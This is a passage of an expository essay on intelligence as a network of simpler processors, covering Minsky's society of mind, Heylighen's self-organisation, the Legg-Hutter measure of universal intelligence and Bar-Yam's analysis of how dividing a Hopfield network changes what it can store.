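# Intelligence as a network of processors: Minsky, Heylighen, Bar-Yam and the idea of a single standalone intelligence

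## What a single, standalone intelligence would be

Several theories from artificial intelligence, complexity science and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) describe intelligence as something that comes from many simpler parts working together, forming a whole that can be part of something larger. Three of these are the "society of mind" of Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research; the theory of collective intelligence of Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist; and the multiscale complexity of the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam. They differ from the usual picture of an intelligence as one mind in one place, such as a person or a machine that thinks roughly as a person does. If they are right, it is not obvious what a single, standalone intelligence would be, or whether there could be one.

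An engineer trying to find out why a footbridge sways more than its drawings predict might look through her notes from an earlier bridge, talk to two colleagues, run a simulation on a laptop and eventually find a loose joint. The number of intelligences that worked on the problem depends on what is counted. There is one if only the engineer counts, three with her colleagues, and perhaps four with the software. The client might say that the firm it hired solved the problem, which makes one again. The count could also include the neurons in the engineer's brain, none of which can understand what a bridge is.

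No study supports the familiar figure of a hundred billion for those cells. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found that it became standard in the literature around 1991. Its replacement, 86 billion, comes from the brains of four men, and Goriely calculates that so small a sample only places the average between 73 and 99 billion. A count of five elderly women's brains by the same method gives 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made that second count, defends the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The difference hardly matters for the bridge, since tens of billions of cells took part on any of these estimates.

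### Processors, networks and nesting

Here, a processor is anything that takes in information, changes state and affects something else. A neuron is a processor because it receives signals from other cells and fires or doesn't, depending on what arrives. The engineer and her simulation program are processors too. A network is a set of processors that feed information to one another, like three people arguing over a drawing.

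In *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence*, a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) reserve the term "collective intelligence" for systems whose components have some agency, intelligence or ability to react of their own, and where this matters to the intelligence of the whole. Having many parts is not enough, since a digital computer, as they point out, consists of billions of transistors. A group of colleagues easily meets the condition, but neurons are a harder case. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell quote the biologist Michael Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who think that even single cells are agents of a modest kind.

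Self-organisation is order that arises from interactions among parts, without a controller imposing it. A flock of birds turns together although no bird leads it. Heylighen's *The Science of Self-Organization and Adaptivity* describes how programmers have reproduced this effect by making each simulated bird keep a minimum distance from the others and follow the average direction of its neighbours. Heylighen argues that even central control has to rest on self-organisation somewhere. The brain directs the muscles, but if some inner mind directed the neurons, one would have to explain what directs that mind, and so on without end. In support, Heylighen claims that small brain lesions normally leave overall functioning intact wherever they occur. This is too strong, since a small stroke in the wrong place can take away a person's speech, but the regress argument does not depend on it.

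Gershenson (2024), in *Self-Organizing Systems*, treats self-organisation as a way of describing systems rather than a fact about the systems themselves. The description is useful for relating what the parts do to what the whole does. The example comes from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. An ice cream thawing at room temperature becomes more disordered in the physicist's sense, but someone waiting to eat it could equally say that it is organising itself towards the right softness.

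A property is emergent when a whole has it but its individual parts do not. Gershenson describes emergence in terms of information present at one scale and absent at another. A chemist could know everything about a single carbon atom and still not know whether it belongs to a diamond or a piece of graphite, which differ in transparency, density and conductivity because their atoms connect differently.

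Nesting means that wholes serve as parts of larger wholes. Cells make up an engineer's brain, for example, and the engineer is part of a firm. Heylighen offers an explanation of why such "boxes within boxes" are common. Sometimes a later event in a chain of causes triggers an earlier one again, forming a loop that keeps itself going. The loop has a boundary because an observer can tell which components take part in it. Several such loops can interact until they settle into a larger loop that contains them. Chemical cycles run inside a cell's membrane, cells form organisms, and food webs tie organisms into ecosystems.

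### One agent and one environment

Most definitions of intelligence start from an individual rather than a network. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) collected ten definitions by psychologists and found that practically all of them treat intelligence as a property of an individual who deals with something external. They condensed the ten into a single definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

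To make this precise, they describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. In one example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads, keeping both coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and whoever pays out are the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess "one", which is right in half the rounds. With heavily biased coins, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice after a while and switch.

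The general measure adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that its total reward stays within a fixed limit:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most, but an agent must do well in a great many environments to score highly. No program can calculate K exactly, so Υ can only be approximated.

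Each term in that sum pairs one agent with one environment. Everything outside the agent counts as environment, so if the agent is the engineer, her environment includes her notes, her laptop and both colleagues. If the agent is instead the firm, the colleagues are part of its inner workings, on which Legg and Hutter place no limits. The formula applies equally well in both cases and offers no way to choose between them, which Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise in *Open Ended Intelligence*. Gershenson (2021), in *Intelligence as information processing*, accepts that an observer must therefore specify the agent's goals, boundary and scale, and concludes that no behaviour is intelligent in itself.

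The one-agent picture is still in use. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions, including reward maximisation and adaptation to an environment, and prefers a seventh, the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. The aim is to rank AI agents against each other and humans, which assumes that intelligences are separate units.

### Three senses of "standalone"

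Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single unit. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the forecast that AI will culminate in "a single, titanic mind". They argue that human intelligence is already a collective property. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and they consider the system more intelligent than the scribe.

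Whether this counts against a standalone intelligence depends on what "standalone" means, and it can mean at least three things. An intelligence is *undivided* if it has no parts that do some of the thinking. It is *closed* if it works without exchanging anything with its surroundings. It is *separately bounded* if it has a definite edge and abilities of its own. People easily mix up these meanings, but an intelligence can fit one without fitting the others.

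The units of Minsky's theory are undivided, but they are neither intelligent nor standalone. Push Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* compares a Minsky agent, the simplest member of such a society, in scale to a simple subroutine in a computer program. The subroutine does no thinking, depends on the rest of the program for its input, and has no use outside it.

A system can be closed without being a single intelligence. If two unconnected, battery-powered chess computers each analyse a position inside the same sealed crate, nothing goes in or out while they work. They still do not form one intelligence with abilities of its own, because one machine or the other can do alone anything the pair can do. The crate is also closed only during the analysis, since each machine had designers and a manufacturer. Hardly anything intelligent is closed over its whole history.

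Gershenson observes that closure also limits how far a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can adapt, because nothing outside it can change its program or data once it starts. The Legg-Hutter measure excludes closed agents because it scores an agent by the signals that pass between it and an environment. The measure allows an agent to have many parts, but it requires a boundary between the agent and its environment.

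The engineer is separately bounded. She has a skin, and she keeps her skill when she changes jobs, although she thinks with billions of cells and relies on other people. A corporation is a less obvious case because it is very divided and open. But Evans and colleagues mention that it has a single legal standing and acts in ways that no member fully controls, so it too has a boundary and abilities of its own. The scribe and the corporation are therefore good evidence that an intelligence need not be undivided or closed. They are not evidence against separately bounded intelligences, since the corporation is one.

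Heylighen describes self-organising systems as "organizationally closed", which can be confusing because such systems can still exchange energy with their surroundings. By "closed" he means the causal loop described above. In his example, liquid in a pan on a hot-plate organises itself into rolls, rising on one side and sinking on the other. The loop gives each roll a boundary, but heat flows through the roll the whole time.

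### Two coins

The two chess computers and the three people arguing over a drawing differ in how much the parts depend on each other. Information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can measure this dependence.

Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it, measured in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing after one sees another. Mutual information is entropy minus conditional entropy, or how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other.

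If you toss two fair coins separately, seeing the first gives you no information about the second. If a rigid rod joins them so that they always land with the same face up, seeing either one is enough to know both. If the rod is loose and the coins agree nine times out of ten, seeing one gives you partial information about the other.

| Coins | Entropy of each coin | Entropy of the pair | Conditional entropy of one, given the other | Mutual information |
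|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Agree nine times in ten | 1 bit | 1.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Always agree | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Every entry in the second column is the same. Someone who tested each coin by itself would find two ordinary fair coins and no sign of the rod, because the link is a property of the pair. In Legg and Hutter's guessing game, a player who concluded from such tests that "one head" was the best guess would lose every round, while "zero" or "two" would win half the time.

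A magnet is like the coin example, but with a vast number of parts. Heylighen describes iron as a mass of tiny magnets. When the iron is hot, they point in random directions, so you can't infer the state of one region from that of a distant one. When it cools, they align, and you can infer the direction of all the others from any one.

High mutual information between a thing's parts does not make it intelligent, since magnets have it too. It also does not show that one part influences another, because two clocks set by the same radio signal share information without ever interacting. Linking parts so that they always move together reduces the number of different things they can do. Two separate coins can land in four ways, but two coins fixed to a rigid rod can land in only two.

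### Minsky, Heylighen and Bar-Yam

According to the MIT News obituary *Marvin Minsky, “father of artificial intelligence,” dies at 88* (2016), Minsky (1927–2016) built a neural network simulator in 1951, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1969. His theory challenges the idea of an undivided mind because it builds a mind from parts that have no minds themselves.

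In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes global society as a living system with a metabolism and a nervous system. His work on collective intelligence counts mainly against the idea of a closed intelligence, because he argues that much of what people call thinking happens through other people and through objects such as an engineer's notes.

Bar-Yam, who founded the New England Complex Systems Institute, studies the scale of a behaviour, meaning how many parts act together in it. A marching army looks like one actor from a hill and like thousands from inside the ranks, and describing it from inside takes more information. His work bears most on the idea of a separately bounded intelligence. He also argues that there is a limit to how much any single controller can manage, which counts against putting all the thinking in one undivided place.

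## Minsky's society of mind

Minsky wanted to explain how something that thinks can consist of parts that don't. Explaining the mind by a smaller thinker inside it would leave the same problem unsolved, so Minsky (1986), in *The Society of Mind*, requires that no part be intelligent. If a part needs intelligence to do its job, Minsky replaces it with several parts that have simpler jobs, and continues until no remaining part needs to think. A theory that broke this rule would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that worked because a person sat inside it.

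The theory began at MIT in the late 1960s, when Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician interested in how children learn, connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer to make a robot that could build with children's blocks. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, recalls that one program looked for a block's edges, and failed when an edge was out of sight or when a mark on the surface looked like one. Another looked for whole surfaces by their texture and shading, and failed in other cases. The robot worked better once it had several methods to fall back on, although it never became truly reliable. The team also had to write programs for things adults don't notice they know, such as not taking the next block from the tower itself.

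### Builder

Minsky's main example is a child playing with blocks. An agent called Builder makes towers, and all it does is switch on three other agents in turn. Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts another block on it, and End decides whether it is high enough. Add works by switching on Find, Get and Put. Get uses Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to close the fingers, while Put uses Move again and then Release. This tree of agents continues down to those that control single muscles.

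No part of this tree can build a tower alone. Find only locates blocks, and Builder is little more than a few switches. To explain where the skill is, Minsky distinguishes agents from agencies. Builder is an agent when seen from the inside, where it only turns other agents on and off, and an agency when seen from the outside, where it and the agents it activates can build towers. Similarly, a driver treats a steering wheel as something that turns the car, while a mechanic treats it as one part that turns a shaft.

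The skill also depends on connections. Someone who knows the names Find, Get and Put could not predict what Builder does without learning which switches on which. Minsky compares this with a box that holds a mouse. Six boards nailed together can hold a mouse, though no single board can, because each blocks one direction. Nobody thinks the box has some extra ingredient. In Minsky's view, "mind" seems more mysterious than "box" only because people know much less about how the parts of a mind fit together.

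A strict hierarchy is too simple for some jobs. If one block hides another, See can't determine how many blocks there are until Move pushes the front one aside, and Move can't do that safely unless See checks the path. Each works for the other, so neither can rank above the other. Such arrangements contain loops and need memory, because See has to interrupt one job, do another and return to the first.

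### Wrecker, hunger and sleep

Children also like to knock towers down, so Minsky adds an agent called Wrecker. Builder and Wrecker both belong to Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All three belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. If the tower is high enough for a good crash but Builder is still adding blocks, Builder and Wrecker need the same hand, one to place a block and the other to knock the tower down.

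Minsky resolves conflicts between agents with the principle of noncompromise. The longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own rivals. If Builder and Wrecker stay deadlocked over the tower, Play-with-Blocks weakens and the child may turn to the dolls. If the conflict continues, Play weakens too, until Eat or Sleep takes over. No part of the child's mind has to choose between Builder and Wrecker, because both lose control of the hand.

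Minsky thinks that the smallest parts of a mind are too simple to negotiate a compromise, as people often do. Only larger agencies could do so, for example by adding one more block to a tower so that it falls with a louder crash.

An agency that loses control can keep working, so a child in bed can go on building towers in imagination. Minsky also explains why a child who has to go to bed sometimes kicks the tower over: once Play has lost control, nothing holds Wrecker back, and one kick takes very little time. The mind doesn't need a topmost centre that settles everything. Minsky points out that some conflicts in a person never end, which would be odd if one part could settle them all.

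The principle fits the common experience that a small distraction is easy to ignore when work is going well and hard to ignore when it is going badly. But Minsky gives no rule for how fast a superior weakens, so the principle is consistent with almost anything the child might do next.

### K-lines and frames

In Minsky's theory, remembering means turning on agents that were active before. He proposes a kind of agent called a K-line, short for "knowledge-line", that does this. When someone solves a problem or has a good idea, a new K-line connects to the agents active at that moment. Activating the K-line later turns those agents on again and partly restores the person's earlier state of mind.

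Kenneth Haase, a student at MIT, compared K-lines to paint marks on tools. Before repairing a bicycle, someone covers their hands in red paint, so every tool they use gets red marks. For the next bicycle repair, they start by taking out all the red tools. If they use a different colour for each kind of job, some tools end up with several colours, just as one Minsky agent can belong to many K-lines.

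A K-line restores only part of a state. Minsky assumes for simplicity that every agent is either active or quiet, and defines a total state as a list of which agents are active and which are quiet. A partial state specifies only that certain agents are active. With ten agents there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 total states, and a partial state that specifies three active agents is compatible with 2⁷ = 128 of them. A mind can therefore be in many partial states at a time, but only one total state. For example, someone can listen to a friend and look for the door at the same time, since hearing and looking mostly involve different agents.

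Two K-lines conflict when they act on the same agents. It is easy to imagine a small white ball, because size, colour and shape involve separate agencies, but very hard to imagine a round square. The K-lines for "round" and "square" both act on the agency for shape, and by the principle of noncompromise neither takes effect.

A similar problem arises when an old memory conflicts with a present thought. If the memory always replaced the thought, people would lose track of what they were doing, but if it never did, it would be useless. Part of Minsky's solution is that a K-line connects firmly to agents at a middle level of detail and only loosely to the others. Someone who hears that Jack is flying a kite may picture a red, diamond-shaped one, because most of the kites they have seen were like that. If they then hear that the kite is green, the connection to red is loose enough that green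 replaces it at once. Minsky calls such easily replaced guesses default assumptions.

Default assumptions also fill gaps in frames, which Minsky had introduced in the 1970s. A frame is a structure with slots for the things that usually go together in some situation. A frame for a birthday party has slots for a host, guests, presents, a cake and a song. In one story, Mary is on her way to Jack's party and wonders whether he would like a kite. The word "present" doesn't appear, but the listener knows the kite is one because it fits an empty slot. Frames can also share slots. If a cube has one frame for each viewpoint, what a child learns about a face from the front is still available when the child moves to the side.

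### Agencies without a common language

Minsky's agents are too simple to send each other explanations. *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology* (Minsky, 1977) had already examined how their simplicity limits communication inside a single mind. Minsky thinks small languages are hard to translate, contrary to what people tend to assume, because the fewer things an agent does, the less likely it is that any of them corresponds to something another agent does. For example, an agency for colour has no use for information about taste.

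A polyneme is a type of K-line that sends the same simple signal to many agencies. When someone hears the word "apple", the apple polyneme switches on. The agency for colour goes into its state for red, the agency for shape goes into its state for round, and others respond with a taste or a size. The signal contains no information about apples, so each agency has to learn its own response beforehand.

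Other signals, which Minsky calls isonomes, have a similar effect on every agency they reach. The word "it" sets one off. In "please put it in this pail", "it" means an apple or a shoe, depending on which the conversation was about. The isonome makes various agencies use whatever they have most recently stored, and doesn't itself represent either object.

Singh's 2003 review of the theory, *Examining the Society of Mind*, describes paranomes, which link short-term memories in different agencies so that a change in one causes the matching change in the others. One agency might represent a cup as to the left of the body, and another might represent it as at the north end of the table. If the cup moves, both representations change together, and neither agency has to send anything to the other or translate for it. Singh thinks this may be the most common form of communication in the theory.

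To connect agents that have no direct link, Minsky borrows an idea from the computer scientist Calvin Mooers. A bundle of wires runs past many agents, and each signal uses a random selection of the wires. If there are a hundred wires and each signal uses ten, there are about 17 trillion possible selections, so two signals are very unlikely to use the same one. Even with five signals on the bundle at once, the chance that together they cover all ten wires of a sixth is less than one in 10,000. A small bundle can therefore carry several messages at once with little confusion. The wires have no meaning at first, so the agents that receive the signals have to learn what the patterns tend to go with.

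All of these mechanisms require the parts of a mind to have developed together, although the parts don't need a common language. Connecting one person's apple polyneme to another person's agencies would be useless, because those agencies would never have learned to respond to it.

### Censors, suppressors and the B-brain

Much of what people learn is what not to do. Minsky proposes two kinds of agent for this. A suppressor recognises the state of mind just before a bad action and blocks the action, so the person has to look for an alternative. A censor recognises earlier states that tend to lead to that one and redirects the person's thinking before the bad idea occurs. The censor saves time but needs far more memory. If ten different states can lead to each state of mind, a censor that works one step ahead has to recognise ten states, and one that works three steps ahead has to recognise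 a thousand. Minsky therefore thinks that nobody could solve hard problems with censors alone, and that people also need a positive plan.

Sigmund Freud suggested that jokes slip forbidden thoughts past a mental censor, but he couldn't explain why people also laugh at pure nonsense. Minsky argues that people need censors to suppress bad reasoning as much as to suppress forbidden thoughts, and that laughing at an absurdity helps them build one. He suspects that censors make up a large part of human memory. They would be hard to find, since a censor that works well leaves nothing to notice. That would explain why psychologists have neglected them, but it also means that the lack of evidence for them can't count against the theory.

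To handle errors that don't depend on the subject matter, Minsky also imagines dividing a brain into two parts. The A-brain connects to the outside world through the senses and muscles, and the B-brain connects only to the A-brain. The B-brain has no information about blocks or sums, but it can detect that the A-brain is repeating itself or has become lost in detail, and interrupt it. Similarly, a management consultant who doesn't understand a company's product can notice that a meeting keeps returning to the same point.

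A B-brain might also needlessly interrupt a repetitive task, such as adding up a long column of figures, and Minsky suggests that people experience this interruption as boredom. If the two parts monitored each other too closely, the whole system could become unstable. There could also be a C-brain that monitors the B-brain, and so on. This regress is harmless because a level that only detects repetition does not have to be a mind.

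### Papert's principle and the water jars

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget showed children two short, wide jars holding the same amount of water. While they watched, he poured the water from one into a tall, thin jar and asked which jar had more. Five-year-olds typically say the tall jar has more, and seven-year-olds say the amounts are the same because it's the same water.

Quite a few of the younger children seem to have the concept of an amount but fail to use it when they can see the jars. When someone pours the water behind a cardboard screen and only describes what is happening, they say that of course the amounts are the same. Most younger children also reach for the taller glass of orange juice even when nobody says a word, which is Minsky's reply to the suggestion that they take "more" to mean "higher".

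Minsky explains the change with an agency called More, which at first contains three agents. Tall responds to height with "more", Thin responds to thinness with "less", and Confined responds with "same" if nobody has added or removed anything. In the younger child, they have a fixed order of priority. Tall determines the answer if it is active, otherwise Thin does, and Confined does only if neither of the others is active. The tall jar activates Tall, so Confined has no influence.

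The older child has the same three agents, with two new managers, Appearance and History, between them and More. Appearance takes its answer from Tall or Thin when only one of them is active, and gives no answer when both are. History takes its answer from Confined. When a jar is both taller and thinner, Appearance therefore gives no answer, and More uses the answer from History.

| What the child sees | Tall | Thin | Confined | Younger child's answer | Older child's answer |
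|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pours the water into a taller, thinner jar | more | less | same | more | same |
| Another jar of the same width, with a higher water level | more | – | – | more | more |
| Another jar with the same water level, but thinner | – | less | – | less | less |

The child's answer depends on how the agents are grouped. If Tall and Confined shared a manager, "more" and "same" would cancel out in the first case and Thin would decide, so the child would say that the amount had decreased. Minsky draws a general lesson from this and calls it Papert's principle, after Papert, who first proposed the explanation. According to the principle, some of the most important steps in mental growth consist of finding new ways to manage existing skills rather than gaining new ones.

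Moving Confined to the top of the original list would also produce every answer in the table. The two accounts differ when someone sees a wide jar and a tall, thin jar without having seen anybody pour. With the rearranged list, Tall would determine the answer, but the new managers would give none, so it would have to come from elsewhere. Minsky mentions that most adults who see only the final scene say the tall jar has more, which fits the list better. The managers can still explain this if there is some further fallback, but then the experiment doesn't distinguish them from a simple change of priorities. The result with the screen is better evidence, because it supports the more basic claim that the younger children already have the knowledge they need.

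### The self, and the search for one principle

Minsky rejects the common idea of a self inside the mind that watches what the senses deliver and decides what to do. He uses the same regress argument that Heylighen uses against an inner mind directing the neurons. He also argues that an undivided self would be useless as an explanation, since a thing with no parts "provides nothing that we can use as pieces of explanation".

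This doesn't prove that there is no such self, because something could exist and be impossible to explain. Brain injuries provide more direct evidence. Minsky notes that damage to different parts of the brain causes different symptoms, which would be surprising if a single undivided thing did all the thinking.

Minsky still believes that the idea of a self is useful. People's picture of who they are and ought to be keeps them from changing their goals too often to finish anything. In one example, Minsky got tired while working on a problem, imagined that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it first, and became angry enough to stay awake. In Minsky's theory, an agency for work used anger to hold off sleep. The agency has to work indirectly because a direct switch would be dangerous. People who could simply turn off sleep would wear themselves out.

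Minsky infers that evolution must have removed most of the direct connections between such agencies. Elsewhere in the book, he warns that too many indiscriminate connections "will turn a mind to mush". A society of mind therefore depends on missing connections as well as existing ones. Neural networks divided into parts are a mathematical counterpart of this idea.

Minsky was just as sceptical about a single principle of thought. In 1962 the computer scientist Allen Newell had recommended that a problem-solving program be "a single personality" that carries one context everywhere. Newell's later system, Soar, tried to produce all of thinking with a small set of mechanisms. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) argues that researchers should take biology as their model instead of physics. He argues that every way of representing knowledge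 fails somewhere, so a mind needs several, and a way to switch between them when one fails. Minsky later accused psychologists of "physics envy" and described the brain as a collection of improvised fixes, citing as evidence the hundreds of brain parts listed in the index of any large neuroscience textbook.

The number of parts in a mind is weak evidence about the number of principles behind it. The human body has hundreds of muscles, and they all contract in much the same way. Minsky also expected that engineers would probably need different kinds of neural network for stories, geometry, and cause and effect. Large language models have since learned to write stories, prove theorems and explain causes with one general design and largely the same training methods. This part of the theory has done badly as a prediction of what engineers would have to build by hand. The trained models may still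 contain specialised parts, and some researchers describe their reasoning as a "society of thought", but that specialisation would come from applying a simple principle to a great deal of data.

### Objections, Singh's replies and *The Emotion Machine*

The most common complaint about the society of mind is that hardly anyone has built one. The blocks robot doesn't count, since it came before the theory and had no K-lines or polynemes. Singh agrees that there had been few attempts and lists some partial ones. Robert Hearn used polynemes and frames to control a simulated robot, and later wrote a programming language out of K-lines. Derivational analogy, a technique that came directly from the K-line theory, stores the whole search that led to a solution, including the dead ends, and reuses it for similar problems. But as of 2003 nobody had built K-lines as Minsky describes them. Soar, by contrast,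 had a series of working versions.

Singh offers two explanations. The first is that Minsky presents the theory in fragments, and its mechanical details are hard to find. The second is that artificial intelligence had split into dozens of subfields, so few researchers could judge a theory that covered everything from vision to humour. Singh concludes that Minsky was probably ahead of his time. This verdict is generous, and Singh had written with Minsky. A theory that leaves most details to others is also harder to build, whatever the state of the field.

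In the 1977 paper, Minsky anticipated the objection that his theory lacked detail. He argued that details are pointless if a machine that uses them still can't think, and that the field was short of ideas about how a whole mind fits together. That is a good reason to begin with a sketch, but it isn't evidence that the sketch is right.

Another problem is that Minsky's definition of an agent is vague and changed over time. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand, so what counts as an agent depends on who is trying to understand it. An unpublished 1976 draft by Minsky and Papert describes the inhabitants of the mind as "sub-persons", and a 1980 paper describes them as smaller minds, but the 1986 book says they have no minds at all. Singh considers the vagueness deliberate, because a neutral word can cover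 parts of the mind that may work in very different ways. Minsky's explanation is that English has no standard pair of words for a process as seen from outside and the machinery that produces it. This justifies having two terms, but it doesn't settle how small or how stupid an agent has to be, and the book's answer to its main question depends on that.

The theory is weakest on learning. In the bicycle example, Minsky notes that it would be a mistake to paint a wrench that didn't fit, and he says that K-lines need cleverer policies, but he doesn't give a complete set of them. The water jars raise the same question, since the older child's success depends on putting Tall and Thin in the same group. Minsky writes that the processes that form the groups must "somehow" use relations between the agents' skills, but he leaves most of this unexplained.

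Singh replies with a list of the kinds of learning in the book. A learner can collect examples, find one description that covers several of them, connect two representations by analogy, or describe old knowledge in a new way. Children also learn which goals to have from the praise and blame of people they are attached to. These distinctions are useful, but they mostly describe what a learner achieves. The society of mind has nothing as definite as the training rule of a neural network, which sets how much each connection changes after each error.

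Minsky's sequel, *The Emotion Machine*, appeared in 2006. Singh had described its main changes while Minsky was still writing it. K-lines now also select emotional states, each of which turns on a particular set of goals, memories and strategies. On this view, emotions are different ways of thinking, rather than interference with thought. The A-brain and B-brain become six levels, ranging from immediate reactions, through deliberate thought and reflection on that thought, to a person's ideals. Each level deals with problems in the levels below it. The book has a clearer overall plan, which partly addresses the complaint about fragments, but it does not supply the missing rules for how agents form and group themselves.

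### Many parts, one mind

These weaknesses affect Minsky's particular mechanisms more than his general claim that thinking happens in parts that can't think. If that claim is right, a person's mind is divided. It also isn't self-contained, because children get many of their goals from their parents and most of their words from their culture. But Minsky never concludes that a person isn't one thing, and he gives several reasons for treating each person as one. A person has one body, which can only be in one place. When Mary tells Jack something, she has to remember that she told Jack and that other people may not know it. It is also hard to think two similar thoughts at once, because they need the same agencies.

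The word "agency" doesn't help find the edge of a mind, because it applies to any collection of parts described by what they do together, including a family clearing a table. The principle of noncompromise is more useful, although Minsky doesn't use it this way. If Builder and Wrecker are in different children, one child can keep building while the other knocks down a different tower. If they are in the same child, they share one pair of hands, and a long enough deadlock between them can end with the whole child going to bed.

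## What a neural network gains and loses when it is divided into parts

Minsky argued that too many connections would ruin a mind, but his theory gives no way to calculate the limit. In *Neural Networks I*, a chapter of the textbook *Dynamics of Complex Systems*, Bar-Yam calculates it for a very simple network that acts as a memory. Dividing the network into separate parts reduces the number of memories it can hold, which raises the question of why a brain would have parts.

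### Completing a pattern

The model is an attractor network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982. Its processors are simplified neurons that are either firing (+1) or quiet (−1), and each has a connection to every other. To store a pattern, one sets all the neurons to it and adjusts the connections. The connection between two neurons becomes more positive if they are in the same state and more negative if they are in opposite states. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that learning changes real synapses in much this way. If there are several patterns, their effects add up:

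J_ij = (1/N) Σ ξ_i ξ_j, summed over all stored patterns

Here N is the number of neurons, J_ij is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, and ξ_i is the state of neuron i in a given pattern.

To recall a pattern, one sets the neurons to an incomplete or damaged version of it. Each neuron multiplies the state of every other neuron by the strength of the connection between them and adds up the results. It switches to +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The neurons repeat this until none of them changes.

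Suppose four neurons have stored the pattern + + − −. The connection between the first two neurons and the one between the last two are then 1/4, and all the others are −1/4. If the network starts from + + − +, the fourth neuron receives −1/4 from each of the other three, a total of −3/4, so it switches to −. The other three neurons receive totals that match the states they are already in, so the network has restored the pattern in one step.

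The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which gave Hopfield a share of that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, compares the way a Hopfield network recalls a pattern to searching for a half-forgotten word through similar ones, such as finding "rake" by way of "ramp". No single neuron contains the pattern. In Minsky's theory, restoring an earlier state takes an extra agent, the K-line, but in a Hopfield network the connections between the neurons are enough.

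### 140 patterns or 1.5 million

Patterns stored in the same network interfere with each other. The pattern being recalled pushes every neuron the right way with a strength of about 1. The others push at random, with a typical combined strength of √(p/N) for p patterns and N neurons. With 1,000 neurons and 10 patterns, this interference is about 0.1, and almost no neurons flip. With 140 patterns it is about 0.37, which flips roughly four neurons in a thousand. With slightly more patterns, the flipped neurons disturb so many others that the network can't recall anything, including the patterns it held before.

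Bar-Yam puts the storage limit at 0.144 patterns per neuron in one part of the chapter and 0.145 in another. *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise* (2025) gives Hopfield's original estimate as 0.15.

A network of 1,000 neurons that stores 0.14 patterns per neuron holds about 140 patterns. If someone cuts it into four separate parts of 250 neurons, each part holds only 35. But the parts now settle independently, so any of the 35 patterns in one part can occur with any of the 35 in each of the others. Storing 35 whole patterns therefore produces 35⁴ = 1,500,625 stable combinations.

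The divided network has about a quarter of the connections of the undivided one and holds a quarter as many whole patterns, so it doesn't have more memory. Bar-Yam also mentions the extreme case in which every neuron's state is independent of the others. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns would then be possible, and there would be nothing to store. A large number of combinations is therefore useful only if the network will encounter them.

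Bar-Yam illustrates this with pictures whose left and right halves are unrelated, such as people's initials. If a network with a cut down the middle has stored A.C. and M.B., it also recognises A.B., meaning that it leaves the picture unchanged. An undivided network would turn A.B. into one of the pairs it has stored. But if the cut separates the top of the picture from the bottom, the new combinations are things like the top of an M on the bottom of an A. The network then holds half as many real pictures and many impossible ones.

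An undivided network also has trouble with similar patterns. If it stores four sets of initials that all end in B, the B in the right half of the picture pushes the left half towards all four first letters at once. About one in eight neurons in the left half flips, and the network loses all four patterns.

This is partly a weakness of Hebb's rule. According to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a rule that accounts for similarities between patterns lets an undivided network store as many patterns as it has neurons, including similar ones. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) compares seven learning rules, and Hopfield's was only average in both divided and undivided networks. The capacity of newer versions of Hopfield's network grows exponentially with their size, and one of them is mathematically equivalent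 to the attention mechanism in today's language models. Capacity is therefore no longer a strong reason to divide a network. A better reason is that a divided network can recognise combinations that nobody stored in it.

### Leaves, tree trunks and sentences

The human visual system processes colour, shape and motion partly separately. If one part of a network stores ten colours, another ten shapes and a third ten kinds of motion, the network can combine these thirty patterns into a thousand descriptions, such as "red, round and falling".

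A network with fully separate parts loses the information about which features go together. In Bar-Yam's example, a network stores brown tree trunks that stand still and green leaves that rustle. If it has separate parts for colour, shape and motion, it recognises all eight combinations of these features, including six it has never seen. One of the six, a brown rustling leaf, is common in autumn, but the network accepts a green rustling tree trunk just as readily.

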